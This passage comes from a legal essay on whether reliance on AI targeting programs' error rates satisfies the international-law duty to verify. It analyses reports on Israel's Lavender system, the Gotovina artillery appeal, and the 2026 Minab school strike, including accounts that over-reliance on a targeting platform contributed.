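3. If a program's measured precision meets the level of certainty the law requires, its nomination is better evidence than the word of an unmeasured source.
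4. A commander who acts on the nomination therefore acts reasonably, and has done what the duty to verify requires.

People who have used such systems find this argument persuasive. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an anonymous Israeli intelligence officer says he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A program is not subject to the grief and anger that distort human judgement.

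The first premise is true. Even the ICRC commentary's passage on "slight doubt" only calls for attackers to seek more information. Wolf points out that proxy features never correlate perfectly with being a lawful target, so an attacker who uses them can know only that someone is probably a lawful target.

The second premise is roughly true, because armed forces seldom have reliable figures for their own mistakes. But a commander can question an analyst or compare informants' accounts. Reviewers have sometimes simply trusted what they were given, as they did before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but that is a poor practice to follow.

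The third premise assumes that someone can tell when a rate "meets" the legal standard. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a tension between relatively indeterminate targeting law and AI's need for clear parameters. Norway's "more likely than not" translates easily into a number, but "reasonable certainty" doesn't. Most people would probably accept 95% as reasonable certainty, so the premise holds in this example. However, the example only compares two sources of evidence. A tested program may be better evidence than an untested informant, but the commander could often have both.

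The argument goes wrong at the fourth step. The premises support the first half of that step, that the commander reasonably believes the warehouse holds rockets, but not the second. The duty to verify also concerns how thoroughly the commander checked, and someone with a reasonable belief may have stopped checking too early.

### The average target and this one

As Sari argues, attackers have to verify the specific target. One could therefore object that a commander who relies on a 95% accuracy rate across a few hundred buildings has not verified the particular building to be bombed.

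Taken strictly, this objection would rule out almost all evidence. A crew that sees a rocket launcher in a yard trusts the sighting because such sightings have usually been right. A tip about a particular house deserves only as much weight as the informant's record suggests. Similarly, the program has examined this warehouse, and the program's precision indicates how much weight to give the result.

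The objection holds against a commander who treats the average as a reason to ignore what the staff know about the building. Suppose an analyst remembers that a food charity was looking for premises on that road in the spring. The 95% figure came from buildings about which nobody had such information, so it no longer applies to the warehouse, and someone needs to find out whether the charity moved in.

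### Whether a good rate excuses skipping a check

The most damaging objection to the argument is that if a drone is an hour away and nobody needs it more urgently, a commander who doesn't send it has not done everything feasible, however well the program did in its tests.

The error rate still matters because it affects how much the drone would achieve. Suppose an hour's flight over each building exposes 80% of the wrong nominations and never leads the force to reject a correct one. At 95% precision, 100 flights would expose four of the five wrong nominations, so preventing each wrongful strike would take 25 flying hours. At 79%, the program's precision across the northern district, it would take about six hours. At 99.9%, it would take 1,250 hours, and a force with other work for its drones could reasonably use them elsewhere.

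If feasibility depends on weighing a check's humanitarian benefit against its military burden, as Wolf argues, a program could in principle be accurate enough to make a particular check unnecessary. An accuracy rate of 95% falls far short of that. Twenty-five hours of drone time is a modest burden for avoiding the bombing of a civilian building, unless the drones are protecting someone else. Even a very high rate would excuse skipping only burdensome checks. A computer can compare the whole list with the current addresses of aid agencies in a few minutes, and it is hard to imagine a rate high enough to justify omitting that check.

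### Whether the rate holds in this place

An error rate measured last year or in another province may be badly wrong for the current operation. A force that moves into a new district can measure the rate again by picking 60 nominations at random and investigating each one thoroughly before relying on the rest. If 57 are right, the local precision is probably between 86% and 98%. This range is wide but much better than a guess, and the force can narrow it by continuing to sample during the campaign.

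Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that when AI is used in targeting, the duty to verify must include precautions that ensure the system is accurate and reliable. On that view, a commander who relies on an error rate measured elsewhere, when a local sample was feasible, has already failed to meet the duty. The reply therefore meets the objection only for forces that do the local sampling.

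### Acting against a person on statistical evidence

In a well-known puzzle in the philosophy of evidence, 1,000 people watch a show, but only 499 of them paid and nobody kept the tickets. A spectator chosen at random is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". Most people still think the organiser shouldn't win a lawsuit against that spectator, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. If 950 people had sneaked in, the organiser would be much more likely to be right, but the spectator could make the same objection.

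A man whom a program marks as a fighter has a weaker version of this complaint, because some of the evidence, drawn from his phone and contacts, is about him. But if he changed his phone and address only because he had fled the bombing, the program would have marked him whether or not he was a fighter. A uniform is stronger evidence, because a civilian probably wouldn't be wearing one. A precision figure combines people marked on good grounds with people marked on bad ones, and a reviewer can tell them apart only by looking at each individual.

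However, an attack on an enemy fighter differs from a trial because it isn't a punishment and because a soldier often can't wait for more evidence, as a court usually can. The legal authority closest to the objection is the Israeli Supreme Court's demand for "most thoroughly verified" information. Most of the standards on doubt don't distinguish statistical evidence from other evidence.

*AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026), a statement by the campaign group Article 36, calls for rules that would stop AI-driven systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, partly to uphold human dignity. It describes these as additional rules, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly contain them. For now the objection to such reliance is stronger in ethics than in law, though it is a good reason to keep checking a target after the system gives it a high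 score.

### When no further check is feasible

Suppose the program marks a barn as hiding a launcher that will probably fire at a town within ten minutes. Thick cloud has grounded the drones and there are no informants nearby. The force tested the program on barns in this district last week, and 95% of its nominations were correct. An analyst reads the file and finds nothing to suggest that this nomination is wrong.

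Here, relying on the known error rate can satisfy the duty because the commander has no other feasible way to verify the target, the certainty is high and the danger to the town is serious. The expected harm to anyone near the barn must still pass the proportionality test. Somewhat lower precision might also be enough if the barn stood alone in a field. The southern district's 27% precision would not be enough, because the barn would more likely be civilian than military.

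Human Rights Watch would disagree with this conclusion. It argues that people who can't tell when a system's inferences are unreliable can't comply with the principles of distinction and proportionality, because they can't test the information to which they are applying the law. This fairly describes an officer who knows nothing about the program's record. But the officer in this example at least knows how often the program is wrong about barns, and would otherwise have to either allow the rocket attack or act on even less information.

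Few nominations are like the barn. If the target is the warehouse and the cloud will clear tomorrow, a check is feasible tomorrow, and the commander needs a military reason for not waiting. A force working through a long list of fixed buildings will seldom have such a reason for every building.

### The comparison with weapons that miss

Armed forces already accept known error rates in their weapons. Gunners who fire at a barracks know from test firings roughly how widely their shells will scatter. They can't check where a particular shell will land before firing it, but the law still permits artillery. It seems inconsistent to let a force accept that five in 100 of its bombs will go astray but forbid it to accept that five in 100 of its AI target nominations are wrong.

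The best-known case on how far a weapon may miss is that of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general. In August 1995 he commanded Operation Storm in the southern part of the Krajina, a Serb-held region, and his artillery shelled Knin and other towns. According to the extracts in Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the ICTY trial judges found that unlawful shelling had led to the deportation of some 20,000 civilians, and sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

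The trial judges had mapped where shells landed. They treated any shell that fell within 200 metres of a legitimate target as deliberately fired at that target, and any shell that fell further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In its judgment on appeal, the ICTY (2012) examined where the 200 metres had come from. Three witnesses had discussed accuracy:

- Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, described a different gun firing from 14.5 kilometres. Internal factors could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range, and external ones, such as wind and air temperature, by 18 to 60 metres each.
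- Marko Rajčić, the Croatian artillery chief, put the error of a 130-millimetre gun at 26 kilometres at about 70 to 75 metres in distance.
- Andrew Leslie, an officer with the UN force in Knin, considered it acceptable for a first shot to land within 400 metres.

None of the witnesses had proposed a 200-metre margin of error, and the trial judges never explained how they chose it. They also applied the same margin to all four towns, although the guns' distance from their targets varied by as much as eight kilometres between towns and Konings had testified that errors grow with distance. For one town, Obrovac, the judges had made no finding about what guns the Croatians used or how far away the guns were.

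The appeal judges unanimously held that the 200-metre standard was a mistake, according to the ICTY's summary of the judgment, but they split three to two over the consequences. The majority held that without an established margin it couldn't rule out that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target, and it overturned the convictions. The choice of margin mattered because doubling the radius from 200 to 400 metres quadruples the area around each target, from about 13 hectares to 50. According to tportal's *Gotovina defence*, the defence argued that only 13 of at least 1,205 shells had landed more than 400 metres from a target, and that no reasonable court could infer an unlawful attack from a 1% error rate.

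The appeal judges stated in a footnote that they took no position on whether weapons with particular ranges of error would be lawful, so the acquittal was not approval of a 1% error rate. They decided that the prosecution had not proved its case. They also insisted that a margin of error needs evidence about the weapon, the distance and the conditions, and that requirement carries over to AI. For a program, the evidence must concern the version, the type of target and the district. Missing evidence helped Gotovina because the prosecution had to prove guilt, but it does not help a commander who is deciding whether to strike, because the commander cannot rely on an error rate that nobody has established.

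The comparison with artillery fails because a false nomination is an error about what the target is rather than where the weapon lands. When a shell misses a barracks, the gunners were still attacking a barracks, and the legal question is whether they expected excessive harm around it. When the program mistakes a home for a barracks, there is no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. Accurate weapons make this kind of mistake worse because they are more likely to hit the family inside.

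The two kinds of error also differ in what anyone can do about them. A gun crew cannot remove the wind by taking more care before firing, but someone can often look at a building before bombing it. Leslie's figure of 400 metres was for the first shot, and an observer can then see where the shell fell and correct the aim. A ruined house looks much the same from the air whoever lived in it, so the force may bomb the next one on the same mistaken grounds. The comparison supports the premise that the law tolerates some known error, but it is little help to a commander who could have checked what the building was.

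### The reported use of Lavender

Israel's reported use of Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza as possible militants, comes closest to a real example of the four-step argument. According to +972 Magazine, which relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, the army used the system only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets, found it 90% accurate, and received approval to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source told the magazine that "mistakes were treated statistically." For alleged junior militants, the only remaining check on a target's status was reportedly whether the target was a man.

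The Israeli military (IDF) denies this, saying it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. If that is what happened, the example doesn't involve reliance on an error rate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully test the reports without access to the systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding concerns the tools' inputs and doesn't settle how analysts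 used the results.

If the magazine's account is right, the sample of 300 people was large enough for a 90% result to put the true figure between about 86% and 93%. It is less clear what the staff measured. The article first describes the 90% as accuracy in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas, and later treats the other 10% as people outside its military wing. These aren't the same, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A civil defence worker might count as a correct result under the first description and as a civilian under the second. One source said the training data included such workers.

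The rate also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample. One senior officer told the magazine that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. The officer also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The original 90% figure would then have overstated the system's accuracy for the people added to the list.

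How much the check for men helped depends on how many of the people wrongly nominated were women. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. If 50 of those 100 are women, a perfect check removes them and raises precision from 90% to about 95%. If only ten are women, precision rises to about 91%. The people the sources described as wrongly nominated included militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. If a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, the new user would have passed the check because he was male, and the strike would have been approved.

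One source defended the practice by arguing that an officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant. That makes military sense, but protecting civilians calls for more checking of junior targets, because the force loses little by pausing to check them or letting them go. The article also reports that the army usually struck these men at home, often with their families. If the harm of a mistaken strike on a family home weighs 20 times as much as the benefit of killing one junior fighter, Schmitt and Schauss's inequality would require more than 95% certainty, which is higher than the reported 90%.

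Dorsey observes that people often treat the errors of decision-support systems as unimportant because they presume that human oversight will correct them. In the +972 account, however, the reviewers stopped looking for errors because the system was usually right, so nobody was left to catch the 10% of cases it got wrong. On the reported facts, the army breached the duty to verify mainly because it dropped checks it had been making, and it would probably have breached that duty even if the system had been 95% accurate.

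### Fifty wrong strikes, foreseen in advance

Knowing the error rate can also count against a force. If it carries out 1,000 strikes on nominations that are 95% precise, it should expect about 50 of them to hit civilians or civilian buildings. If the errors are independent of one another, the number will very probably be between 36 and 64, and the chance of there being none is effectively zero. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, according to +972 Magazine. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of them would have been marked wrongly, although the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

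An officer who approves one strike can truthfully say that the target was probably lawful. The general who sets up the campaign can't say that about all the strikes together, because the general knows that dozens will be wrong, but not which ones. Foreseeing deaths isn't the same as intending them, and a government that opens a motorway also foresees that people will die on it. But the general, unlike the approving officer, can hire reviewers, raise the threshold or look for a fault that many of the mistakes share, such as an out-of-date map. Knowing that mistakes will happen makes it harder for the general to claim that such precautions weren't worth taking.

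At some point a high error rate may make the method unlawful. The Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method the attacker can't direct at a specific military objective. Wolf thinks that relying on proxy features with an extremely high rate of false positives may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human operators don't correct it, but doesn't give a threshold. A program that is right 95% of the time clearly distinguishes between civilian and military buildings. The program in the southern district also does so in a sense, since it is 180 times as likely to mark a military building as a civilian one, but a force that struck its whole list there would hit nearly three civilian buildings for every military one. That would be very hard to describe as a method directed at military objectives. Precision is therefore the figure that matters here, and anything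 below half looks indefensible. Above half, much depends on whether anyone reviews the list, because a force that strikes every nomination automatically has adopted the program, including its errors, as its method of attack.

A commander who doesn't know the error rate is in no better legal position. Human Rights Watch points out that the ban on indiscriminate attacks covers methods whose effects an attacker can't limit as the law requires, and argues that nobody can limit effects they can't anticipate. A force that has measured its program's errors can at least anticipate them.

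Recklessness concerns the liability of individuals. In *Galić*, the judges accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and adopted the ICRC commentary's description of a reckless person as someone who accepts that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Read literally, that description would cover any commander who has seen the test results and ordered a strike anyway. It would also reward commanders who refuse to test their programs. On a more sensible reading, the question is whether the commander had a good reason to run the risk. A commander who knows about the 5% error rate, makes every feasible check and strikes the remaining targets is accepting a risk that nobody could feasibly remove. Cancelling the review to save time, despite knowing the error rate, means accepting deaths that the review would have prevented, and leaves the commander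 with a much weaker defence.

The defence can also get weaker as a campaign goes on. At 95% precision, the first 200 strikes should include about ten mistakes. If investigators on the ground find 40, the program is performing worse than it did in its tests, and bad luck is not a plausible explanation. A commander who keeps striking the list after reading their report is no longer relying on a known error rate of 5%, because the best available figure is now 20%.

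## The Minab school strike as a test of the duty

The warehouse example is invented, but a real case also involved an outdated file. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The evidence strongly suggests that the United States carried out the strike. Because the Pentagon has not released its investigation, that evidence consists mainly of satellite images, video, officials' accounts to reporters and the findings of a UN inquiry.

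### The building, the file and the strike

The history of the school building is the best-documented part of the case. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from the month after the strike, draws on New York Times reporting and satellite images. The building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, the Iranians fenced it off from the base, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

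The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commands with target data, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, reportedly created the coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images. This account comes from a preliminary military inquiry. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, described the inquiry's finding on 11 March as a "targeting error". The account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the Pentagon and fits the images, but a preliminary finding can change.

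Two other reports are less certain but, if true, would make the failure worse. According to press reports, an analyst had made a note about the site in a system that did not connect to the target database. According to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, and the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed either report.

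American officials said air strikes across Iran began at 9.45 am local time, and the provincial governor said missiles hit the school at 10.45, according to Amnesty International. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Just Security describes three impacts in quick succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and phoned parents to come and get them, and the second missile hit that room.

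The weapons were almost certainly American. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and the United States is the only party to the war known to operate Tomahawks. Amnesty found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the IRGC compound, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. That makes it unlikely that a missile meant for the base went astray.

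Counts of the dead vary. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials put the toll at 156 or more, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found in its September 2026 report, A/HRC/63/61, that the strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Earlier articles gave totals of 165 to 175. These differences don't affect whether the attackers did enough checking.

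### The pace of the campaign

Published figures for the pace of the American campaign may differ because the campaign slowed down. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours, or 1,250 a day. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, a guest post on a Duke University law blog, gives a total of more than 15,000 by late March, with another 300 to 500 each day. At about 450 a day, the 10,000 targets after the first four days would have taken a little over three weeks. The Opinio Juris figure of 1,000 a day is for targets that AI systems generated, which a force does not necessarily strike. All these figures are second-hand and give only a rough idea of the pace.

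The pace of the campaign explains little about the Minab strike. The missiles hit the school about an hour into the war, so planners had almost certainly put it on the target list before the fighting began. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, and an attacker's own deadline is a poor excuse for not checking a fixed target.

### What part AI played

Accounts of AI's role changed between March and September. In March, Semafor reported that officials blamed people rather than software. That same month, Just Security wrote that investigators were considering whether an AI-assisted targeting system had contributed, although officials thought it unlikely.

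In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review as saying that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes of the Minab school strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) retells Bloomberg's investigation under a headline that overstates AI's role. Bloomberg's report concerned the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform associated with Project Maven, which some staff had apparently expected to flag stale data.

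These accounts are compatible. The officials who spoke in March may have meant that software did not pick the school, which fits with a DIA entry that people had failed to correct. Bloomberg's account is about the later checking. Staff could have missed the human mistake at that stage because they thought a program was looking for such mistakes. Just Security raised a similar possibility, that a tool drawing on old DIA codes might have given those codes "a false aura of analytical confidence".

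How far staff could rely on the lack of a warning depends on how often the program catches outdated entries. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries in a database are wrong because the buildings have changed use. If the program flags 18 of them and no correct ones, only two of the remaining 982 entries are wrong. If nobody designed it to look for changed buildings, it flags nothing and all 20 errors remain. In both cases the officer sees an entry without a warning, but a force can tell which case it is in by planting entries it knows are outdated and counting how many the program flags.

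Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, whoever or whatever proposed it, so whether the United States breached that duty does not depend on what role, if any, Maven played. An officer may have copied the DIA entry into the strike list by hand, Maven may have read the entry and proposed the building, or an officer may have proposed it and colleagues approved it because Maven gave no warning. In each case, the planners relied on a classification that was about ten years out of date when recent images would have contradicted it.

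AI's role affects who else was at fault. If staff relied on Maven to find stale entries, whoever put it into service should have found out whether it could do so. If Maven only displayed a map, the fault lies with the people who maintained the database and those who trusted it.

### Which part of verification failed

Individuation, one of Sari's four components, seems to have worked. The missiles hit the building the planners had chosen, whereas the planners of the Belgrade strike had the wrong location for their target. The legal reasoning at Minab was also sound given the planners' file, which described the school as part of a naval base. A building inside a naval base is normally a military objective.

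The main failure was in assessing reliability. An entry about a building's use is only as reliable as the most recent observation behind it, and this one's classification dated from before the separation. The planners also failed to gather information that would have corrected it, although commercial satellite images and openly available mapping data both showed the conversion.

A reviewer could have followed every formal step without finding the mistake. Under US doctrine, military lawyers examine targets at each level of command. If the lawyers at Central Command saw only a file that described a naval building, they would have had no reason to object. Just Security's conclusion that the failure was systemic is probably right, but the doctrine also tells targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources and not simply accept codes inherited from a database. If officers skipped that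 review, they failed to use an existing safeguard.

### What the planners could feasibly have done

Several checks would have taken very little effort. An analyst could have compared the entry with a recent satellite image or searched online for what stood at the address. A computer could have compared all the coordinates on the list with the known locations of schools.

The image check is the slowest of these. If it takes half an hour per target, it would take 625 staff-hours to check 1,250 targets, which is about one day's strikes at the early pace. Ten analysts working eight-hour days could finish in eight working days. Even if the school was the only mistake on the list, the check would have taken about four staff-hours for each person who died there. The check is clearly justified under Wolf's test, which weighs the lives a check saves against its military disadvantages.

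Just Security adds that the base was a fixed installation in a "non-denied access environment", meaning that American forces could observe it freely. That seems optimistic about drone surveillance before the war, because Iran had air defences, but American forces could buy satellite images of Minab without sending a drone.

The UN mission considered the school "clearly identifiable". A defender of the planners might object that the signs of a school look obvious only in hindsight, and that an analyst examining the hundredth building of the day might take a painted sports field for a place where sailors exercise. This is a reasonable objection to relying heavily on any single feature, but it is weaker against the combination of a new fence, three entrances open to the public and brightly coloured walls. An analyst who remained unsure should have asked for more information, and under the rule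 on doubt a school is presumed not to be in military use.

The staffing cuts that Bloomberg reported don't excuse the state either, because a government that reduces the number of people who check targets can plan fewer strikes for the opening day or take longer to prepare them. The cuts might excuse an analyst who had 300 files to check in a day and told a superior that this was impossible.

Iran also had duties to protect its civilians. Amnesty International (2026) called on the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible, and the introduction to Boothby's post raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a base. That question would matter more if blast from a strike on the base had killed the children, but the attackers aimed at the school itself. Under Article 51(8) of the Protocol, one side's failure to protect its civilians does not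 release the other from its obligations, including the duty to take precautions.

### The database and the ignored warnings

The duty of constant care also clearly applies to this case. However often that duty requires a force to update its database, ten years is far too long to leave an entry unchanged for a building that the force may bomb. Once planners selected the site for attack, the United States also had a duty to verify the target, even if the law leaves database maintenance to its discretion.

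A force that builds warnings about outdated entries into its database has taken a sensible precaution. If commanders then bypassed those warnings, their conduct is harder to defend than if the force had never thought to include them.

There may be an innocent explanation. If the database attached the same warning to thousands of entries, an officer might have come to treat it as a formality. It would have been better to sort the entries by urgency. An analyst needs to check a warning about a building on the edge of a town that day, while one about a bunker deep inside a base can probably wait. Lawfare similarly argues that failing to update "no strike" lists, which record places that forces must not attack, could itself put US forces in violation of the law.

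A commander responsible for hundreds of targets could not have personally studied each one, but could have asked the staff which entries nobody had checked against an image from the past year. A truthful answer would have included the school. The commander could then have asked what evidence the staff had apart from the DIA entry, and what they would expect to see if the entry was wrong. For a building next to a public street, they could have looked for children, and an image from a weekday morning would probably have shown them.

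If someone was watching after the first impact and saw pupils or parents, that person had a duty under Article 57(2)(b) to try to stop the later missiles. If all the missiles were already on their way and nobody was watching, that duty probably never arose. According to Just Security, releasing several missiles without any human reassessment could itself raise a serious concern about constant care. That argument depends on how far apart the missiles arrived. If the gap was only a minute, there would have been little to reassess, but if the principal had time to move the children and phone parents, someone may also have had time to look at the site.

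### Whether an honest mistake excuses the strike

American politicians have called the strike a mistake. According to Lawfare, Senator John Kennedy told reporters that the United States would never do such a thing intentionally. No public evidence suggests that anyone at Central Command knew the building was a school. Whether the mistake excuses the strike depends partly on how one reads the rule of distinction.

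Just Security reads the rule as an objective obligation, under which the target must actually be a military objective. On this reading, the attack breached the rule no matter how careful the planners were. The United States holds that an attacker satisfies the obligation by acting on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful.

The objective reading is the simpler reading of the text. It also lets a state accept responsibility and compensate victims without treating a careful officer as a criminal. But it fits awkwardly with the rules on doubt and verification, which assume that attackers must act on incomplete information. It would be odd if someone who did everything feasible, and was reasonably certain of the target, still broke the law through bad luck. The judges in *Galić* tested a person's status by what the attacker could reasonably believe, and Quéguiner thinks a state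 is not responsible for a mistake made despite all feasible precautions. On balance, a reasonable mistake probably excuses a breach of distinction, though not everyone accepts this.

An unreasonable mistake does not excuse an attack. If the reports about the outdated entry are right, the planners had no good reason to think the building was still part of the base, so both readings lead to the same result at Minab. Human Rights Watch (2026) reached that conclusion within two weeks. Sarah Yager, its Washington director, said the inquiry's reported findings showed a violation, more than "a blameless mistake".

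Failing to verify is a separate breach because it concerns how the planners reached their decision. Suppose the 12 structures hit inside the IRGC compound were all military, but the planners had taken them from the same database without checking them. The strikes would have respected distinction, but only by luck. The planners would still have breached the duty to verify, because they didn't make feasible checks before attacking. This kind of breach can occur many times in a campaign before it kills a civilian, and an investigation limited to strikes that killed civilians would miss most of them.

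### From a breach to a crime

Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. Whether a violation is a war crime depends mostly on the mental element, meaning what the person knew or intended. The main possibilities for Minab are as follows.

| Finding | What someone would have to show | On the facts reported so far |
|---|---|---|
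| Breach of the duty to verify | Planners omitted a feasible check | Very likely |
| Breach of distinction | The building was civilian and, on the US view, the belief that it was military was unreasonable | Likely |
| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A service member negligently failed to perform a duty they knew of or should have known of | Possible, if investigators can trace the failure to a person |
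| War crime of launching an indiscriminate attack | Recklessness, on the UN mission's approach | Disputed |
| War crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects | Intent and knowledge | Unlikely |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally attack civilian buildings. The planners clearly intended to hit the building, but to be guilty they would also have had to know that it was civilian. An honest mistake, even a foolish one, therefore defeats the charge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Statute, so a trial in The Hague is unlikely anyway. The American war crimes statute is no easier to use, because it covers murder and intentional injury but excludes collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack.

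For these reasons, Just Security said in March that a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed on the facts then known. It favored charges under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which punishes dereliction of duty and doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a school. But Article 92 applies only to uniformed personnel, so if the person who should have corrected the entry was a civilian employee of the DIA, a court-martial could not try them under it.

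### The UN mission's finding

Six months later, the UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the American strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime (quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, 2026). *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on an anti-war website, says the mission concluded that the failure to identify the school was "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted "wilfully", by which the mission meant recklessly.

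Anzalone also writes that the mission found the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. This means that the attackers aimed at that building and did not hit it by accident while attacking the base. It doesn't mean that they knew children were inside. On that reading, the mission's account of the facts is close to the preliminary American one.

The two legal conclusions also conflict less than they appear to. Just Security mainly addressed whether anyone had the intent and knowledge that the Rome Statute requires. The mission asked whether the attackers were reckless, the lower standard accepted in *Galić*. A planner who should have considered the risk but never did is only negligent, which doesn't meet the recklessness standard.

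New information also came out between March and September. Just Security doubted that commanders could be liable for their subordinates' crimes unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The reported database warnings only partly meet that condition, because they seem to have concerned old intelligence in general rather than the school in particular. But a commander who dismisses several hundred warnings that entries are out of date has little reason to be confident that every building still has the same use.

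The mission's inference of recklessness from poor checking has some support. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but argues that gross failures to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. This makes sense when the risk was so obvious that the planners must have noticed it. It works less well for an old database entry, because people often trust such entries without thinking about them, and if the planners never opened a recent image, they could not have seen the playground and decided to ignore it.

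Attributing recklessness to "the US" is also difficult because a state can be responsible for a violation, but a crime needs a guilty person. Suppose one officer dismissed the warnings, a second chose the coordinates and a third approved the strike, and each assumed that one of the others had checked the building. Together they knew enough to recognise the risk, but perhaps none of them knew enough individually. Their combined knowledge would show that the organisation failed badly, but not that any of them was reckless.

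Whether the attack was indiscriminate is also debatable. The word normally suggests shelling a whole district, but these missiles hit a building that someone had chosen. The mission's better argument is that an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and that attackers who don't check whether a building is military haven't directed their attack at one. This is coherent, but it would make almost every serious failure to verify a war crime. Article 85 of the Protocol defines the crime more narrowly. It requires the attacker to know that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and someone who believed the building was an ordinary part of the base would not have known that.

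Some critics of the mission have little sympathy for the American campaign. An Opinio Juris post calls the war crimes analysis unconvincing, though its author has no doubt that the United States and Israel committed war crimes in Iran. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) describes the finding as one of an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify, and thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The State Department told CNN that the report wasn't credible and pointed out that the United States had left the Human Rights Council, which created the mission. That objection to the institution doesn't answer the evidence about the school.

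"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information and Iran refused it unhindered access, so the mission had to rely largely on images, videos and interviews. Its finding is a good reason for a criminal investigation, but it would not be enough to convict anyone. The case for a breach of the duty to verify is far stronger, because it requires no proof of what any individual was thinking.

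Customary law and its own rules require the Pentagon to investigate credible allegations of this kind. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported calls on 13 July for the findings to be published. In September the Pentagon told CNN that the investigation was ongoing, and it does not appear to have published anything since. Its records could show which officers saw the database warnings, whether any concerned this building, and whether anyone was watching when the first missile hit.
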